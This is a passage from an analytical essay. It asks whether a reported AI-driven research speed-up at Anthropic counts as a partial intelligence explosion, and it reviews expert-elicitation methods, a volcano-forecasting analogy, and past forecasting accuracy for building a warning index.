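Tadepalli considers a different kind of compute, the chips that run experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and research compute stays the same, software progress becomes 4 to the power 0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. If the company also quadruples its research compute so that the researchers can test all their extra ideas, progress becomes four times as fast.

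On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of that fourfold gain and compute contributes the rest. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% would give AI a share of about 44%. This calculation is simplified, but it agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half once research compute is included. His argument starts from Anthropic's incentive to buy the compute, and METR's public report does not verify how the company allocates that compute.

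If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too, so it isn't obvious that the compute should count against AI. Anthropic's policy appears to count it that way, since it lists compute among the "other factors". The distinction also matters for how fast the feedback loop can run. If every gain in research labour needs a matching gain in chips, the loop can run only as fast as the company can obtain chips. That limit wouldn't apply if AI labour could sustain the loop on its own.

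### How the finding fits each definition

The speed-up at Anthropic is too small to count as an intelligence explosion under any natural reading of GovAI's definition. At 1.9 times the old pace, two years of progress take between 12 and 13 months. At 2.8 times, the top of METR's interval, they take less than nine months, which technically counts as "years in months". But GovAI warns of a development that could be the most consequential in the history of technology, and a company that gets about eleven months ahead of schedule in a year, as it would at 1.9 times the old pace, doesn't match that description.

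Forethought's feedback loop requires the speed-up itself to keep growing without extra compute. A trend that is steeper but straight could equally come from a single improvement in method. The rise from Anthropic's earlier estimate of about 1.7 to METR's 1.9 might be an early sign of compounding, but both numbers lie well inside the uncertainty. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". People are therefore still involved in those parts. Nobody has yet measured whether the acceleration compounds, but Cotra argues that if it does, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

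Anthropic's own threshold is the only one that the company may have met. The measured rate is 1.9 times the baseline, which is close to double. AI only has to be a plausible cause, and even a share somewhat below half could count as substantial. Whether Anthropic met the threshold depends partly on the baseline. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and it lists an unusually slow baseline among the reasons the true acceleration could be smaller. If Anthropic had an earlier and faster run of three model generations, the ratio to that run would be below 1.9. The answer also depends on a forecast, because the threshold requires that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic has clearly not met the alternative criterion, replacing its whole research staff, because its most important work still depends too much on people.

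### Should it count as a partial episode?

A partial episode is a measured speed-up that people attribute largely to AI and that falls short of an intelligence explosion. There is a fairly good case that Anthropic's year was a partial episode. METR, an outside group with unusual access, measured a near-doubling, and Anthropic's private estimate in August was close to that figure. The AI-led share of the company's research also rose sharply during the year. METR's staff do not seem to have been looking for this result. Mowshowitz was surprised to learn that they had not expected a substantial acceleration.

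However, most of the evidence comes from a single company, Anthropic, and one company can speed up by catching up with another. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of the year, but Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a company can grow this way by taking market share. His test is whether Anthropic keeps growing faster than the older industry trend once it makes up most of the market. An equivalent test for capabilities would be whether the whole frontier keeps moving faster now that Anthropic leads it.

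The measurements also concern tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, so the link to broader ability is uncertain. A partial intelligence explosion would differ from any other productive year in what caused the doubling, but the explanation of that cause rests on a guess whose basis the public can't inspect. Someone who trusts METR should probably count the episode as a partial intelligence explosion, but the evidence that others can check shows only a doubling with several possible causes.

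It seems reasonable to record the year as a probable partial episode with a disputed cause. It does not qualify as an intelligence explosion under either definition that describes one, but leaving it out would discard the closest thing to relevant experience that exists.

### What one entry adds

There is now one probable event to test the index against if it is meant to predict AI-driven doublings at a company, but none if it is meant to predict intelligence explosions. In the second case, an indicator that fired in 2026 will count as correct if an explosion follows soon and as a false alarm if progress levels off. Statisticians call such unfinished cases censored, and scoring this one now would mean guessing the outcome.

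Even for predicting doublings, the entry isn't a fair test of every indicator. METR identified the acceleration mainly through AECI, at least in public, so AECI can't be credited with detecting it. An indicator can be credited only if it was measured separately from the event.

The AI-led share of research is a more useful test, but the episode can't be used to infer much about this indicator's weight until the dispute over what caused the acceleration is settled. In February 2026, four months after the acceleration began, the share was still under 1%. If AI drove the acceleration from the start, the indicator missed the beginning, perhaps because AI can help people a great deal before it leads any of the work. That would support a low weight for early warning. If a new training method started the acceleration and AI took over later, the share rose at about the right time, which would support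 a fairly high weight.

The episode is also a reason to doubt broad capability scores. In its August report, Anthropic described an internal model, Model 2, as a noticeable improvement on Claude Mythos 5 for the company's own use. Yet Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher on AECI, about a month of progress. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, guesses that the score understates the model because the company did not bother to give it a wide range of skills. If companies increasingly build models for their own research, the models that contribute most to an explosion may get unremarkable scores on a general index.

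Without a prior, an indicator's hit rate over one episode can only be 0% or 100%, so one episode cannot support precise weights. The episode could still show which indicators moved early and which did not move at all, if outsiders could see the readings. METR saw internal metrics on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most useful, so for now only Anthropic and METR can compare those measurements with the acceleration.

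## How can experts supply the weights?

The hit rates have to come from someone's judgement, because neither the quiet years nor one disputed episode can determine them. Structured procedures for getting numbers from experts are called elicitation. Several well-established procedures produce weights for other kinds of indices, such as rankings of countries by technological achievement. In most of them, experts judge how important each indicator is, not how far an alarm should move the odds of an intelligence explosion.

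### Dividing 100 points

In budget allocation, the simplest procedure, each expert divides 100 points among the indicators and the designers average the results. They can also show the experts the averages and repeat the exercise until the answers settle. d'Hombres (2019), in *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends the method for up to eight to ten indicators. A panel of three might produce these weights for an AI index (the numbers are invented):

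| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-led share of research work | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Labour uplift | 30 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| Capability trend | 20 | 20 | 40 | 27 |

The weights depend on which experts are asked. d'Hombres describes a poverty index whose weights came from 42 experts in ten countries. On ten of its subcomponents, the experts from China had very different views from the rest. Designers also adjust the experts' weights. For an index of cultural cities, three groups of experts gave "cultural vibrancy" 43 points on average and "creative economy" 35, but the final index gives both 40.

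### Comparing indicators in pairs

Many people find it easier to compare two things than to divide points among eight. In Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process, an expert judges which of two indicators is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). The table below uses the numbers from d'Hombres's worked example, with AI indicators in place of the original labels. Each entry is the importance of the row's indicator relative to the column's.

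| | Labour uplift | AI-led share | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour uplift | 1 | 1/3 | 5 |
| AI-led share | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Pretraining loss | 1/5 | 1/7 | 1 |

The designers approximate the weights by dividing each entry by its column total and then averaging across each row. Labour uplift gets 28%, the AI-led share 64% and pretraining loss 7%.

The method includes a check on whether the expert's answers fit together. This expert rated the AI-led share as three times as important as labour uplift, and labour uplift as five times as important as pretraining loss. The AI-led share should then be fifteen times as important as pretraining loss, but the expert answered seven. (The scale stops at 9, so fifteen wasn't available.)

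Saaty's consistency ratio measures how serious such mismatches are. In a perfectly consistent table, the largest eigenvalue equals the number of indicators, which is 3 here. In this table it is about 3.065. Dividing the excess by one less than the number of indicators, or 2, gives 0.032. Random answers to a table of this size give about 0.58 on average, so the ratio is 0.032/0.58, or about 6%. The usual limit is 10%, though some people allow 20%.

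Experts are often inconsistent when they compare indicators in pairs. When scientists at the Joint Research Centre compared eight indicators of technological achievement, their consistency ratios ranged from 1.1% to 45.5%, where a higher ratio means less consistent answers. Fatigue may explain some of the inconsistency, since eight indicators require 28 comparisons and ten would require 45. A low ratio isn't evidence of good judgement, because an expert who always prefers a useless indicator still gets a perfect score if the comparisons are in proportion to one another.

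### Weighting the swing

Both methods leave the word "important" undefined. The UK government's guide to comparing policy options, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in 2024, uses the example of buying a family car to show why this is a problem. If all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it doesn't help to choose between them, even though almost everyone would call it very important.

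Swing weighting therefore asks about a specific change. For an AI index, it might go like this:

1. The panel sets a low and a high reading for each indicator, such as 1% and 80% for the AI-led share, 1.5 and 10 for labour uplift, and 15 and 30 points a year for the slope of the ECI.
2. The experts imagine every indicator at its low reading and choose the one whose move to the high reading would matter most. That swing gets 100 points.
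3. They score the other swings against it. Labour uplift might get 80 points and the ECI slope 20.
4. The designers divide by the total, which gives weights of 50%, 40% and 10%.

If the panel had set the high reading for the AI-led share at 30% instead of 80%, the swing would be smaller and the indicator should get fewer points. Tying points to specific readings improves on budget allocation, in which an expert might give the AI-led share 40 points without having any particular readings in mind.

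### Why importance is not a likelihood ratio

A single importance score can't show that an indicator is weak evidence when it fires and strong evidence when it doesn't. Suppose an indicator fires when AI does most of the routine engineering at a leading company. An expert could reasonably call this extremely important, because a feedback loop is hard to imagine without it. The hit rate might be 99%. But routine engineering may be easy to automate whether or not an explosion follows, so the false-alarm rate might be 90%. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.1, and an alarm should barely change anyone's mind. The absence of an alarm would cut the odds of an explosion to a tenth of their previous value (1% divided by 10%).

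Swing points could come closer to the right weights if the experts judged each swing by how far it would move the odds. In the invented record of 20 events and 200 quiet years, going from no alarm to an alarm changes the log odds by 2.58 for indicator A and by 2.94 for indicator B. An expert who knew that record perfectly would give B 100 points and A 88. Those points would be in the right proportion, but nobody could recover the changes in log odds from them.

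The missing scale can greatly change the probability an alarm reports. Suppose a panel gives one indicator 60 points and another 40, and the designers treat these as log weights for an alarm. They could use 0.6 and 0.4, or 3 and 2, because the points set only the ratio between the weights. If both indicators fire and their errors are independent, the smaller pair raises a 10% probability of an explosion to 23%, while the larger pair raises it to 94%.

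Points also have to add up to 100, so adding an indicator to the index takes points away from the others. But an alarm's likelihood ratio doesn't shrink when an unrelated indicator is added. And an expert can't use ordinary points to express that an alarm should lower the odds, as an alarm on public test scores might.

Points can still be useful for other purposes. The Joint Research Centre's *Step 5*, another set of slides on weighting, distinguishes weights that express relative importance from weights that express a trade-off between indicators. An index of national technology can reasonably reflect what its designers value, because "technological achievement" exists only as they define it. An intelligence explosion either happens or doesn't, so a warning index needs weights that track its probability.

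### Asking for the rates themselves

The direct approach is to ask experts for the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. An interviewer first has to fix the event, the period and the threshold, and can then ask two questions:

- Of 100 futures in which an intelligence explosion starts within a year, in how many has AI's share of research at a leading company already passed 60%?
- Of 100 futures in which none starts within a year, in how many has it passed 60%?

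If an expert answers 60 and 15, the likelihood ratio for an alarm is 60/15 = 4, and the log weight is 1.39. For no alarm, the ratio is 40/85 = 0.47, and the log weight is −0.75. Of the four methods, only this one produces weights that designers can add to the starting log odds, then convert the total into a probability.

The weights can still be badly wrong. People can check the 15 against quiet years as they accumulate, but they have no explosion to check the 60 against. The question about the hit rate is also strange for a sceptic, who has to imagine that explosions are possible after all and describe what the world would then look like. Someone who believes in the Amdahl model may have no settled idea of how an explosion could happen despite the tasks AI can't do.

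Overlap between indicators makes the interview much longer. If indicators A and B tend to fire together, experts have to estimate how often B fires in futures where A has fired. Five indicators can fire in 32 combinations, so a complete description takes 31 probabilities for futures with an explosion and another 31 for futures without one. Designers would probably ask only about the pairs most likely to overlap.

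Researchers who study cyberattacks already ask experts to turn test scores into probabilities. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task that a hypothetical AI model could solve in a set of security tests, then asked them to estimate the probability that a criminal group using that model would succeed in developing and deploying malware. Repeating the question with harder tasks gave a curve relating test results to risk.

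*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a study in which nine experts gave four numbers for each quantity: the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Letting experts state their own confidence is meant to reduce the common tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. But the method takes a lot of work. One model of ransomware attacks had ten risk factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 of these four-part estimates.

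### What several rounds can fix

Experts will disagree whichever question the designers ask, partly because they understand it differently. The Delphi method tries to remove this source of disagreement by asking more than once. Experts answer separately and give reasons, see the others' anonymous answers and reasons, and then may revise their own. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used three rounds with 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk.

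The anonymity is meant to weaken conformity and the influence of status. A junior researcher can contradict a famous one without either knowing whom they disagree with. The feedback lets experts learn from each other's reasoning and correct misunderstandings. Suppose five experts estimate a hit rate at 20%, 30%, 35%, 40% and 95%. The written reasons show that the expert who answered 95% was thinking of an explosion already under way, not one still to come. After the misunderstanding is corrected, that expert answers 50%. The mean falls from 44% to 35%, while the median stays at 35%.

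Delphi studies often aim for consensus, but both cyber studies used a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) that does not. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it, the experts make private estimates, discuss the points on which they disagree most, and estimate again, but do not have to change their answers. The organisers then combine the second estimates mathematically. IDEA seems better suited to an AI index because experts really do disagree about whether an explosion is possible, and pressure to agree would hide that.

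Some confusion remains even after several rounds of rating. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but their harm scale had no category for harm to an AI. Several experts noted that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than how much they thought the risk mattered.

A large panel can also look more accurate than it is. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% probability that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The 95% interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes how precisely the panel estimates average expert opinion, so it would narrow with more experts even if they all shared the same mistake. Saeri and colleagues caution that such averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

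Another difficulty is that some of the people who know most about AI acceleration work at AI companies and can't share their evidence with a panel, even an anonymous one. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores replacing the panel with language models, which could answer hundreds of questions cheaply. But language models, like human experts, have only learned from a history without an intelligence explosion.

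### A pilot with conditional forecasts

The closest anyone has come to eliciting weights for an acceleration index is a small study that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute and reported in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). It asked people how likely a large acceleration was, and then how likely it would be if AI achieved certain results. The participants were 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Five of the 8 experts had a relevant advanced degree or had done machine-learning research, and METR acknowledges that the 8 don't represent AI experts in general.

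The event was a threefold acceleration, which the study defined in terms of "effective compute". If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. The question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

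It is hard to compare models released years apart because few tests suit both. Earlier research often used pretraining loss, which doesn't capture later improvements such as reasoning. The study instead asked forecasters to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value. METR and the institute still found signs that some participants had interpreted the concepts differently.

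An acceleration of this size is more than Anthropic's threshold requires but much less than the most dramatic versions of an intelligence explosion. It could also happen without AI doing any of the research, since effective compute also includes gains from extra chips and human ideas. Both groups thought that a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely and that improvements made after pretraining were the most likely to speed up.

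The median expert gave the threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. On the assumption that AI had outperformed human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the expert median rose to 20.5% and the superforecaster median to 18%.

Neither the experts nor the superforecasters thought that a score above human level on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day, would be very informative. Many participants already expected such a score by 2027. One wrote that developers would end up training to the test, even if unintentionally, and another that the tasks left out novelty and open-ended planning. By contrast, the expert participants thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

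We can convert these forecasts into likelihood ratios. The median superforecaster starts with odds of 8 to 92, or 0.087, and moves to 18 to 82, or 0.22, after the news about month-long projects. Dividing the new odds by the old gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.5.

| Hypothetical result | Group | Before | After | Implied likelihood ratio | Log weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at month-long projects | Superforecasters | 8% | 18% | 2.5 | 0.93 |
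| AI outperforms people at month-long projects | Experts | 20% | 20.5% | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| A panel agrees that AI can replace researchers | Experts | 20% | Above 50% | Above 4 | Above 1.39 |

The conversion assumes that each pair of medians behaves like the beliefs of one consistent person, which may well be false. Suppose three forecasters start at 5%, 20% and 30% and move to 15%, 21% and 60%. The medians go from 20% to 21%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.06, yet two of the three think the news more than triples the odds. A better analysis would calculate each person's ratio and then combine the ratios, though with 8 experts the result would still be rough.

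If the medians are a fair guide, experts and superforecasters disagree about how strongly seeing AI compete with people on month-long projects would indicate acceleration. One of the study's main findings was METR's conclusion that this observation would resolve most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration. Their forecasts do end up close together, but they start far apart, so the groups must give the same evidence different strengths. In an index, the experts' weight for this indicator would be almost zero and the superforecasters' would be substantial.

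The conditional forecasts alone also don't give a weight for the absence of an alarm, because that depends on how likely the forecaster thinks the result is. If the median superforecaster gave AI a 30% chance of success at month-long projects, the implied hit rate would be 68% and the false-alarm rate 27%, and failure would cut the odds of a threefold acceleration by more than half. If they gave it a 10% chance, the rates would be 23% and 9%, and failure would cut the odds by only 15%. The likelihood ratio for success is 2.5 in both cases, so designers also need to ask forecasters how likely they think success is.

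The two groups disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to the world. Both estimated the probability of four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts but didn't close the gap. Their written reasons suggest that the experts took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and expected this to transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on whether a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence. They also expected technical and physical barriers, and human intervention, to prevent the extreme outcomes.

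METR calls the results suggestive and some of the medians fragile, because individual answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The study is more useful as a demonstration that people can answer such questions than as a source of weights.

Conditional forecasts can also help designers decide which indicators to include. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters about events that would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and 8 superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecasts. These estimates determine an event's value of information, which is high only if the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecast substantially. For example, an event that would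 raise a forecast from 10% to 60% but has a 1% chance of happening produces an expected shift of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points for an event that would raise it from 10% to 25% and has a 30% chance.

Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The eight raters had to make quick judgements about very small probabilities, so the exact factor means little. Still, it seems worth asking experts what would change their minds before choosing indicators, since the measurements that attract the most attention may not be the ones that would change experts' minds.

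### A volcano that has not erupted since 1538

Volcanologists near Naples have faced a similar problem for longer. Several hundred thousand people live in Campi Flegrei, a large volcanic crater. It last erupted in 1538, about 4,000 years after the previous eruption, and the only observations from the months before the 1538 eruption are descriptions in chronicles. The ground has moved repeatedly since the 1950s. During the worst recent crisis, from 1982 to 1984, the authorities evacuated about 40,000 people from Pozzuoli, but no eruption followed.

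Selva, Marzocchi and colleagues (2012), in *Operational eruption forecasting at high-risk volcanoes*, built a forecasting model for the caldera with the help of about 30 experts, who met for five elicitation sessions over roughly five years. The model divides the path to an eruption into three steps and multiplies their probabilities. When the instruments show nothing unusual, the monthly estimates are as follows (the last column is an analogy, not part of the model):

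| Step | Probability in quiet times | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unrest begins | 2.7% | AI progress speeds up well beyond its earlier trend |
| Moving magma is the cause | 50% | AI's own research is the main cause |
| The magma reaches the surface | 12% | The speed-up grows into an intelligence explosion |

Together these give a probability of about 0.16% a month. When an instrument shows something unusual, the model switches to the indicators the experts chose.

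In each session, the experts answered privately. Each first voted for up to five colleagues who understood the caldera well, and the votes determined how much each expert's opinions counted. Each expert then chose indicators and thresholds for the three steps. For the magma and eruption steps, they also scored each indicator 1 or 2 for how informative it was. An indicator entered the model if experts with enough votes had chosen it, though borderline indicators got a reduced weight. In the final version, accelerating earthquakes and acid gases each had a weight of 1 for the eruption step, while new fractures had 0.4.

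Many thresholds were gradual. For example, fewer than 5 small earthquakes a day counted as normal and more than 15 as definitely abnormal, with a sliding scale in between. The group also decided how long each sign should continue to count after it appeared. Early answers varied widely, but by the fourth session the list of indicators had become short and stable.

Selva and colleagues avoided asking for probabilities because many volcanologists aren't used to them. The experts could instead discuss earthquakes and gases, which they knew well. But scores of 1 and 2 are importance points, which have no scale, so the model needs a separate mathematical function to turn the weighted signs into a probability. Part of the forecast therefore comes from that function rather than from what the experts know about the volcano.

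When the team ran the finished model on data from 1981 to 2010, the model correctly identified the 1982–84 crisis as abnormal. Its estimated chance of an eruption within a month was about 20% from mid-1982, peaked at nearly 40% in the summer of 1983, shortly before the evacuation, and fell to around 10% in late 1984. The estimate stayed below 10% in the smaller episodes after 2000.

Selva and colleagues point out that the high values match what some volcanologists felt at the time, but the values still look too high. If the chance of an eruption were 20% a month for a year, the chance of no eruption that year would be only 7%. The lack of an eruption may have been luck, and one crisis can't show whether the values were wrong. The run also wasn't an independent test, because the experts chose the indicators and thresholds about two decades after the crisis, knowing how it had ended.

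Much of the procedure would work for AI. The volcanologists agreed on their rules in a calm period, so nobody would have to argue about thresholds during an emergency, when political pressure is greatest. They can also revise the rules. *Forecasting the evolution of volcanic unrest* (Ferrara, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2024) set out to recalibrate the model as activity at the caldera increased. The three steps suit AI well because they separate questions that a single index would combine. For example, METR and its critics mostly agree that Anthropic's progress sped up but disagree about the cause.

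Choosing experts by their colleagues' votes would probably work less well. At Campi Flegrei it made little difference to the central values, though giving everyone an equal vote produced a wider spread. AI researchers disagree about whether an explosion is possible, so a vote might mainly measure which camp had more members on the panel. Designers could instead weight experts by their forecasting record, but the median expert has underestimated progress on several AI tests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

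The greatest difference is in the last step, where an AI panel would have no comparable past cases to consult, though it could follow the rest of the procedure. The volcanologists could look up the outcomes at similar calderas around the world, where about one episode of unrest in six had ended in an eruption. They assumed that magma causes half of all unrest, which made the chance of an eruption about one in three once magma was moving. They gave this estimate only as much weight as about two past cases, and the lack of eruptions at Campi Flegrei since 1981 lowered it to 12%. They also knew from other volcanoes that an eruption after a long dormancy usually follows an obvious escalation.

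## How well have experts judged the speed of AI progress?

Weights elicited from experts can be no better than the experts' judgement. Many of the experts' forecasts about ordinary AI progress can now be checked against what happened, and researchers have also compared people's beliefs about how much AI speeds up their work with measurements of that work.

### Forecasts that have come due

For the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, who answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

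| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of about 65. But they all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one independent result than to four.

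Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts had also been more optimistic about green technology, and there the optimism was mistaken. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 600,000 tonnes from the experts and 320,000 from the superforecasters. The experts' advantage on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism about technology.

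Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The choice of questions somewhat favored these rules, since many concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the median showed no advantage over extending the trend.

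An earlier contest had similar results. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind did so by the widest margin. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers' stated probabilities matched the outcomes better, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

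The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so the score is rough.

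A less clear-cut example is the panel's forecast, made in the spring of 2026, of how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The median forecasts therefore implied only about 20 minutes of further improvement in more than seven months.

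People who follow AI closely have sometimes done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, recruited mostly through the AI Digest's social media account and newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
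| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the test forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The revenue forecast was the worst, partly because the survey supplied an outdated starting figure. But many respondents assumed that revenue would at most triple, and tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

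Forecasts of acceleration itself are scarcer. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, well below METR's estimate of 1.9 times for Anthropic. METR's estimate is uncertain enough that Greenblatt may prove nearly right. However, Mowshowitz puts METR's finding several months ahead of the schedule in the *AI 2027* scenario.

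These errors directly affect an index. Suppose designers in late 2025 had asked the panel for a programming score that would be very unlikely in 2026 without an unusual acceleration. The median expert expected 14% that year, so a threshold of 33% would have looked safe, but AI systems would have reached it within weeks. Experts who underestimate ordinary progress also underestimate false-alarm rates, and so give capability indicators too much weight. Some of the recent misses may instead reflect a real acceleration, but the tournament forecasts were already too low for scores reached well before late 2025.

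### What people believe about their own speed-up

Labour uplift is harder to forecast than a test score because people have trouble judging it even afterwards. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR with 16 software developers working on large projects they had known for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI tools.

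| Source | Estimated effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economics experts, in advance | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
| The developers, in advance | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measurement | 19% more |

The 95% interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues caution that the result applies to experienced people working on mature code with high quality standards, so it is weak evidence of AI's usefulness in other settings. The developers' error is more relevant to an index. They had just completed 246 tasks between them and still believed that AI had made them faster.

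Taking 20% less time means working at 1.25 times the normal speed, and taking 19% more means working at 0.84 times. The developers therefore overstated their relative speed by a factor of about 1.5. Designers could raise the threshold to correct for this if every survey overstated uplift by the same factor, but the factor may change as the tools improve and fashions shift. In the survey results, that would look the same as a change in uplift.

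METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, starting in August 2025, but by then developers were less willing to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without it. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

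Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand, and that AI cuts the time by 5% on eight of them and by 90% on the other two. AI saves 22% of the total time, but if the developer holds back the two tasks on which it helps most, the trial will show a saving of only 5%. METR thinks that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates and is redesigning the study. Trials are the most reliable way to measure uplift, but they have become harder to use at a time when uplift has become more important.

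METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI tripled their speed. They reported a smaller gain in the value of their work, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question's wording. Some of the extra speed may go into tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard when a plain chart would do.

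Some of the respondents' estimates look too high. METR examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. Two of them had results METR could see publicly, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Knowing about the trial might have corrected their bias or introduced a new one.

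Two ways of estimating uplift at Anthropic also give different answers. Staff reported a median uplift of 4 times in a company survey in March 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated about 2.8 times in its July note, based on Anthropic's report that each contributor was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding, that AI helped only with coding, and that output depends equally on code and other work, which makes the uplift the square root of 8.

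But AI may write more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines with access to AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Dividing 8 by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much useful code, the square root of which is about 2.1. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, and some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The staff's answer of 4 isn't necessarily an exaggeration, since it can include help with work other than coding.

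The choice between these numbers matters for Anthropic's threshold. By Tadepalli's formula, an uplift of 4 would make software progress slightly more than twice as fast, even without extra research compute. An uplift of 2.8 would make it 1.8 times as fast, and 2.1 would make it 1.5 times as fast.

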